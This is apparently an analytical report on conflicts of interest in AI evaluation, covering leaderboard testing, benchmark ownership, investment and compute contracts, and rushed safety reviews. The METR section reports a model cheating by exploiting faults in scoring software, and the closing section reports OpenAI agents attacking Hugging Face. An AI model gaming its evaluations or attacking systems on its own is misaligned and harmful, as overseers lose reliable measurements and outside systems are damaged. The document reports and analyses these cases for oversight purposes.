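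Fresh votes are a better defence. The luck that helped a version get chosen in private testing does not carry over to votes cast after its release. If 2,000 votes from private testing give a score that is 20 points too high, 2,000 fresh votes will reduce the error to about ten points, and the error will keep shrinking as more people vote. Arena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. After the criticism, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It also said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

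Singh and colleagues also found that developers receive the questions visitors put to their models and can train on them. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 30% between them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, its win rate on a test made of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Fresh votes can't correct for this advantage, because Arena's voters really do prefer a model trained this way, but it may be no better at anything else.

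Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops its own models. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing visitors one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. They had an interest in the outcome and disclosed it. They also acknowledged that Arena, which began as an academic project, may have come to favour large developers through a series of small concessions.

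### Choosing which tests to announce

A developer can also report accurate scores but choose flattering tests. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests and each wins ten by luck. If each developer announces only the ten its model won, both will appear to have the better model.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 39% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, and sometimes a single developer's description changed between announcements. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to make models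 comparable.

Companies increasingly write the benchmarks too. Across all the highlighted benchmarks, 44% of authors worked in industry and 39% in universities. For new 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 65%.

This pattern would make selective reporting easy to hide, but it also has innocent explanations. A developer announcing an image model needs different tests from one announcing a coding model. Baack and colleagues also looked only at launch announcements, not system cards, where developers often report more. Most importantly, they could not see unpublished scores. Establishing selective reporting would require evidence that developers had run the missing tests and done badly on them.

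### When a developer owns the test

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is a well-documented case of a developer paying for a test of its own models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI created it, and OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at its core. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions.

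Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3. Even then, Epoch AI did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's marketing gave o3 a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and many did not know that OpenAI was funding the work.

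In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% figure. The developer had therefore announced a record score on a test it owned before any outsider had checked the score.

OpenAI could have benefited from its access in two ways. The cruder would be to train the model on the solutions. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI against this. One reader urged it to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

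OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose between versions of a model without breaking the agreement. This would raise the reported score, as on Arena, but by less. If a model solves 25% of 300 problems, luck gives its score a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 30%. A gain of about five points is worthwhile, but it could not by itself explain a jump from 2% to 25%.

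The 50 problems with hidden solutions offer some protection against training on the answers. If a model scored 25% but could solve only 10% of problems without such training, it would solve about five of the 50 instead of the expected 12 or 13. If it could solve 20%, it would solve about ten, and luck could easily account for the difference. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had fully supported setting these problems aside, which a company planning to cheat would have had little reason to do.

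In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping questions private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The result depended on which abilities the hidden questions rewarded, because a private test can still measure abilities that users don't need.

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain why good tests may be hard to fund. Few experts can write questions that the best models get wrong, so the questions become more expensive as models improve. The maker of a test also earns only part of what the test is worth to society, and so stops improving it too soon. Suppose another check of the answers would cost $1 million and be worth a total of $3 million to the people who rely on the scores. If the maker could earn only a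 fifth of that, $600,000, it would skip the check.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organization corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. The number of mistakes fits Esposito and Zhang's argument, although it may only reflect how hard it is to check research-level mathematics. The mistakes could also help to detect cheating. A model that often gave the incorrect official answers would probably have seen them, unless it was making the same errors as the mathematicians.

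After the criticism, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Before each project, it now asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It still works with the companies it tests, listing an audit of FrontierMath's data with OpenAI in 2026 and evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has some financial interest in the industry's success no matter who pays for a test.

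### How METR scored a model that cheats

An evaluator that owns the test and publishes everything may still have to make choices that change the result. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring software instead of doing the task.

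A made-up example shows how the decision about counting cheating can have such a large effect. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 25 and fails in 35. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is under 16 hours. If the evaluator excludes the attempts where the model cheated, the rate is 40 out of 75, or 53%, and the horizon is slightly over 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65% and the horizon is much longer. The evaluator then has to guess how the model would do on tasks longer than most in the test. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and did not regard the June estimates as robust.

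The right way to score cheating depends on the question being asked. A company that wants to leave a model working alone overnight should count cheating as failure, because the work won't be done. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried may not want to count it as failure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could therefore choose the figure that suited the developer and still give a legitimate reason for it. METR published the range, so readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring choice.

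METR takes no fees from OpenAI but depends on it for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as partnerships with the developers. METR says it does such work partly to test arrangements for outside evaluation, so it could lose part of its programme as well as its access if it quarrelled with a developer.

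It is hard to say which figure a developer would have wanted from METR. OpenAI could show customers a time horizon of 270 hours as proof that its model can do weeks of work, but it might prefer to show 11 hours to a regulator worried about models acting without supervision.

### Strong enough to sell and weak enough to release

Developers have a stake in the results of many capability tests. They gain from high scores on abilities that customers pay for, such as coding. But under a developer's safety framework, a high score on a dangerous ability can delay a release or make it more expensive, which gives the developer a reason to prefer a low score.

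A developer that wants high scores on coding tests and low scores on hacking tests could get both by changing the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If it gets ten attempts and only one has to succeed, its chance rises to about 65%. If the developer allowed ten attempts on coding tests and one on hacking tests, the same level of ability would look impressive in one part of the system card and harmless in another. The low hacking score would also be misleading, because a real attacker can usually try again.

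The two temptations sometimes overlap because, as Leicht argues, developers can also benefit from mildly frightening results. A developer might therefore want a model to score just below the level that would require additional safeguards.

If both temptations affected results, developers would report higher scores than outsiders on commercially useful abilities and lower scores on dangerous ones, for the same model under the same conditions. The largest published collection of scores cannot confirm or rule this out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so those scores could not be compared with anyone else's.

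Different organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The 94 cases include gaps in either direction, and some may be between two outside organisations. The five-point threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two identical runs will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time.

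Developers also leave out details that could help explain a gap. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, and the outsiders gave only 17% of them. Without these settings, nobody can tell whether a developer's higher score comes from bias or from letting the model generate more text.

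Results reported only by the developer were most common where a high score has commercial value. They made up 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks by itself, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This gives developers more opportunity to exaggerate what their models can do than to understate the models' dangers. But the safety figure covers public benchmarks, not the private tests for dangerous abilities in system cards, for which outsiders usually have no second score.

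Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the study, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among his funders. The study is nevertheless more critical of developers' own reports than of outsiders', so the companies' funding evidently did not prevent an unwelcome finding.

### OpenAI's case against a coding benchmark

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support from coding benchmarks on which its models scored well. A developer that cared only about high scores would have little reason to do this. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software and was among the 15 benchmarks that developers highlighted most often in 2025.

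OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. It reported in February that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

The finding about training was against OpenAI's interest because it cast doubt on high scores that the company had used to promote its models. The finding about faulty tests was more convenient because it suggested that the best models are better than their scores. About 82 of the 500 problems had such tests, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still score only about 84%. OpenAI may also have had little left to gain from a benchmark on which its rivals were doing well.

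The audit is therefore better evidence that a developer will sometimes discredit its own good results than that it will publish bad ones. A harder test would be whether OpenAI reported a fault that had inflated only its own scores on a benchmark where it led by a wide margin and still had room to improve. Reporting it would mean giving up a real advantage.

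## Investment and computing contracts that depend on milestones and dates

A good test score helps a developer win customers and investors, but a single score rarely decides how much money the developer receives. A contract could change that by tying a payment to a test result. If an investor had to pay $35 billion as soon as a model passed a certain test, everyone running the test would know how much money depended on the result. A contract could also rush a safety review without mentioning tests, if it made a late release ruinously expensive. The best places to look for a financial stake in a particular finding are OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and Amazon, while Anthropic's computing contracts are the most likely to show a stake in meeting a date.

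### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this arrangement through the companies' announcements.

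At first, it was up to OpenAI to declare that it had reached AGI. This gave it a serious conflict of interest, because a declaration would have let it keep the technology or sell it elsewhere, while Microsoft would have gained if OpenAI did not declare AGI. OpenAI also had reason to hold back, since it relied on Microsoft for computing power and the charter's definition of AGI left much open to legal dispute.

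OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. As Willison recounts, The Information reported that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate all the profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Tests of ability mattered much less under this definition, because a model could outperform people at most jobs and still not count as AGI if competition kept its profits low. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay it everything it was owed. OpenAI would have gained from a high profit forecast and Microsoft from a low one, so the conflict of interest moved from capability evaluations to financial estimates.

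In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer API access to OpenAI's models through its cloud business, Azure. OpenAI would therefore have gained from verification at Microsoft's expense. The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it had no role if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it. The panel's independence would have depended on who chose and paid the experts.

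Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first, so a later verification would have taken away less of Microsoft's access. Verification in January 2027 would have ended the rights about four years early, compared with less than a month early for verification in December 2030.

Microsoft and OpenAI removed the clause in April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Neither company's rights now depend on whether OpenAI has AGI, although Microsoft,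 as a large shareholder, would gain from any news that raised OpenAI's value.

OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, even though it had a good commercial reason to do so in early 2026. It wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared this would breach their contract. Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated new terms in person instead. The clause may still have influenced how OpenAI described its models, and the panel might have rejected a declaration.

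### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon agreed on 27 February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, paying $15 billion by the end of March and $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy all of them if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones".

The milestone appears in the published contract only as a "Mandatory Funding Event", and the companies blacked out its definition. OpenAI had to report the event within two business days, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or sooner if the companies' commercial partnership ended.

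Press reports guessed that the milestone was AGI. If they were right, $35 billion for OpenAI depended on a finding about its own model, which OpenAI itself had to report. If the milestone was instead a sales target or a quantity of Amazon's chips in use, OpenAI would have had no stake in any evaluation. Altman's remarks suggested that the milestone was not AGI. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC, as GeekWire reported. Taken literally, that doesn't rule out AGI, because reaching this milestone would have triggered a payment, not ended the deal.

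Amazon finished paying within about five months. It invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion after that, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon gave no reason. According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported that neither condition had been met and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. 张 describes the milestone as a major technical breakthrough, while LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of the same report, calls it an innovative product.

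The contract supports the view that Amazon paid by choice. If OpenAI had met the milestone, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares at once unless the law prevented it, but Amazon bought them in at least two parts. The price per share was fixed in February, so Amazon had good reason to buy early if it expected OpenAI's value to rise. Amazon did not wait for OpenAI to list its shares, so the postponement of the listing to 2027 did not delay the payments.

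The milestone therefore does not seem to have determined when OpenAI got paid. Amazon's freedom to pay early may have mattered more. While $35 billion was outstanding, OpenAI had good reason to impress Amazon, and a strong new model would have helped. But any company feels that pressure from an investor who has not yet paid.

The contract also contains a redacted "Specified Event" that could hold the payment back. If this meant a serious accident, for example, the clause would have given OpenAI a reason to be careful beforehand and to play down the accident afterwards. Outsiders can't judge the effect without knowing what the event was.

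Some funding triggers do not depend on test results. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic could not unlock that money by reporting that a model was safe, dangerous or unusually capable.

### What Anthropic must pay for computing

Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes that minimum whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and can end the contract early only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its contract with Google, for at least $114.5 billion, has similar terms.

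The agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a larger stated value but is easier to leave. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could then end the arrangement for roughly another $9.3 billion.

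Totals for Anthropic's commitments need careful reading because they can include spending that isn't firmly committed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned that a widely quoted estimate of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that an earlier draft of the prospectus gave a total of $518 billion or more, about 80% of which either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to spend about half of the later total of $895.4 billion by the end of 2030, and that $69.8 billion was due within a year of September 2026.

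None of the terms Tom's Hardware lists depends on a test result or a model release. Most of the dates set when suppliers must deliver capacity and when Anthropic must start paying for it. If these contracts speed up releases, they must do so indirectly, by making delays more expensive.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a developer pays $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity and has set aside $500 million of that capacity for a new model. It expects the model to add $1.2 billion a month to its sales, $200 million of which would go to the cloud companies that resell the model. At the safety review, testers ask for another month, which would cost $50 million in staff and outside help.

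The table shows what that month would cost, in millions of dollars, under three arrangements. Under the first, the developer can stop paying for capacity it doesn't need. Under the other two, it must still pay the full $3.1 billion.

| Effect of the delay | Pays only for capacity used | Must pay anyway, capacity idle | Must pay anyway, capacity put to other use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales lost | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
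| Reseller fees saved | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Extra testing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Computing charges saved | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| Earned from other use of the capacity | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| **Cost of the delay** | **550** | **1,050** | **650** |

Under a fixed contract, the delay costs $500 million more than under the flexible arrangement if the capacity sits idle, because the developer can't save money by not running the model. If the developer can earn $400 million by using the capacity for something else, the difference falls to $100 million.

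The table omits the $3.1 billion bill because, under a fixed contract, the developer owes it whether it releases the model in March or April. A manager who counted the bill as a cost of delay would put that cost at $3.75 billion, nearly six times the correct $650 million. This mistake could lead the developer to rush a release even though the contract gave it no good reason to.

The table also assumes that the developer loses the month's sales for good. That is realistic if a rival will overtake the model on a fixed date, regardless of when the model is released. If a later release would not shorten the time the model sells for, most of the $1.2 billion would arrive a month late, and the delay would cost much less.

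Financial Express reported that Anthropic took in about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. If a new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, delaying it by a month would have reduced sales by about $565 million, nearly doubling the quarter's loss before counting any savings.

### Whether fixed costs hurry a release

Anthropic could easily afford such a delay. At the end of September 2026, before its share sale, it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Together, these were nearly twice what its computing and other contracts required over the next year, and the $565 million in lost sales would be less than half a percent of the total. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used little of its investors'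 money.

Anthropic's reserves would run out sooner if its growth stopped. It expected to spend about $447.5 billion under these contracts by the end of 2030, more than three times its cash and investments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic must therefore keep releasing models that customers want, but it can survive a delay to one of them.

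The same bills also give Anthropic a reason to be careful. If an accident led a government to ban a model or large customers to leave, Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google their minimum payments. High fixed costs make lost sales more damaging, whether they result from releasing a model too late or from releasing an unsafe one.

Delaying a model need not leave computing capacity idle, which weakens one argument for rushing its release. Anthropic said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it paid under its long contracts. If it delayed a model, it could use the spare capacity to serve customers with older models and buy less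 short-term capacity.

A developer that delays a release could also use the computing capacity for research. Anthropic manages its computing as one shared pool, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A developer could hold back a finished model for a month and train the next one in the meantime. It would then lose some sales without falling far behind its rivals.

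Safety tests compete with paying customers for chips, so a developer short of capacity may resent a long evaluation even if none of its chips would ever sit idle. Holding back a new model may also waste capacity, because a more efficient model can serve more customers with the same chips. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price and partly through better efficiency.

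The dates when new computing capacity arrives could add to the pressure. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*, often long before anyone can test the models that will run on it. If testing runs late, the bills may start before the sales meant to pay for them. Anthropic warned investors that its profit margins might shrink for this reason. Now that its shares are listed, a bad quarter can also lower the share price, which may worry managers more than the cash does.

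OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services in October 2025 and another $100 billion of Amazon's, over eight years, in February 2026, GeekWire reported. OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter were much larger than Anthropic's, so Anthropic's reserves don't indicate how easily OpenAI could afford a delay.

### What would connect a contract to a decision

The clearest evidence would be a contract that tied money to a test result or a release date, as Boeing's contract with Southwest tied money to the regulator's decision on pilot training. The AGI clause came closest, but it concerned a model's general ability rather than its safety, and the companies removed it before it took effect. Amazon and OpenAI could show whether their contract was similar by publishing the milestone. It should no longer be commercially sensitive, since Amazon has already paid.

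Even a contract like that would show only a conflict of interest. Proving that it changed a decision would require records from the safety review, such as an email asking testers to finish before a payment fell due, or versions of a report from before and after a manager mentioned the cost of delay. No such record has become public for the Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic contracts.

A release close to a contract date would be weak evidence that the contract influenced it. If a developer releases a model every two months, any contract date will fall within a month of a release. To detect an effect, as Carpenter and colleagues did with drug-review deadlines, a researcher would need data on many releases, the contract dates and the dates when the developer originally planned to finish testing.

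Researchers could also check whether OpenAI described its models as closer to AGI before the AGI clause was removed in April 2026 than it did afterwards. Under the clause, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI could have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. However, its models also improved during that time, so its later claims might be bolder simply because they were true.

If a developer showed its contracts with investors and suppliers in confidence to an outside evaluator working inside the company, the evaluator could report whether any payment depended on the result or date of a test, without revealing the price. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised may not include these contracts, because many employees never see them. Evaluators would probably have to ask for them separately.

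## Safety reviews and the timing of releases

OpenAI's testers and former executives, some speaking anonymously to reporters and others under oath, have described safety reviews that were too short or that someone tried to avoid. These accounts are better evidence that money changed safety reviews than contracts are, because nobody has found a contract that proves it. There is also evidence against this influence. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model, citing safety, and OpenAI also paused some of its training.

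### How long OpenAI's testers had

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post reported that the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model before testing began.

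A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, defended the process. He admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. In April, he had anticipated the problem and agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

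The fallback plan is the strongest part of this defence. It made serious faults easier to report, because reporting one would not have forced the launch to be cancelled. But the plan could not help with a fault that the tests missed. The advisers who reviewed the results also knew in advance that they would have little time to analyse them.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, including many who were dismayed by how OpenAI tested it. That expectation may have been reasonable, but a short test can be inadequate even when a model is likely to pass. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a dangerous fault, and that one week of testing would catch the fault 60% of the time and three weeks 90%. After a clean one-week test, the chance that the model has the fault is still about 2%. After a clean three-week test, it is about 0.5%. The longer test would catch an extra fault in only 15 of every 1,000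 launches, so a developer could use the shorter one for years without an accident while running about four times the risk of releasing a faulty model.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time further, giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can save time on tests that a developer already knows how to run, but it helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

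Both reports rely mainly on anonymous sources, but OpenAI did not deny the short timetables, only that they had made the testing worse. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, believed they had, and described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Unlike the US drug regulator, whose deadlines Congress had approved, OpenAI chose these dates itself and could have moved them.

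### GPT-4 in India

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The trial in April and May 2026 produced sworn testimony about two safety reviews. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and stood to benefit if the case held OpenAI back, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) pointed out.

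OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that GPT-4 reached users in India before the board reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion".

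Microsoft seems to have been more responsible than OpenAI for the GPT-4 tests in India. Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft ran them through its search engine, Bing, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the tests informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned them.

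There is some evidence that Microsoft had a commercial motive for launching the new Bing when it did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, because it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Some Microsoft employees worried that OpenAI's own ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", according to the Lokmat Times' summary of the report. Microsoft launched it anyway, and in February 2023 the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) found that users in India had apparently seen similar behavior months earlier. Microsoft could therefore have learned about the problem from its own test, but it launched the new Bing before fixing it.

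### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, is harder to interpret. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. She had checked his claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

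Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer was answering a hypothetical, so his reply is not evidence that Altman did it. Musk's side was also paying him $1,500 an hour, though he said that was his usual consulting rate. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her is stronger evidence, but it does not establish that the model reached customers without a review.

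Murati also limited her criticism. According to a Verge report reproduced by techyes, she called it "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023. She now runs her own AI company, so she has some interest in OpenAI's reputation too.

Two former directors described similar problems with oversight. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with directors. A board cannot check whether anyone reviewed a model if it does not know about the release.

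Altman defended his honesty in general terms, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Molo raised former directors' accusations that Altman was dishonest, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations, Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. He argued that OpenAI could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI only by becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI said Musk had wanted a for-profit structure himself and sued only after he failed to get control.

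Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a finding on whether either model had skipped a safety review. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, so it did not rule on their merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

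### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also release a model sooner by changing the standard used in its safety review. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that let it adjust its safeguards if another leading developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

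The clause makes some sense, because a second dangerous model may add little to the danger from the first. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2%, and a rival's unprotected model raises it to 6%. A similar model from OpenAI might raise it only to 7%, because most attackers would already have the rival's. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had added much less risk than its rival. But if four developers each added one percentage point for the same reason, together they would add four points, as much as the rival did.

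Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf concluded that the earlier promise had been marketing.

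Both readings may be partly right. Anthropic's new rule is realistic about competition, since in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues only a team with a big lead can take full precautions without losing. But under the rule, the promise to pause will rarely apply when the race is close, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to rush. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders can at least find out when it has relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

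### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

A developer may not need a special clause if it can decide when its existing rules apply. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can, on its own, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

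After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts said the models involved appeared to have reached the framework's Critical level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought a plain reading of the framework supported this view but admitted that the wording left room for dispute. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical and said its review was still under way.

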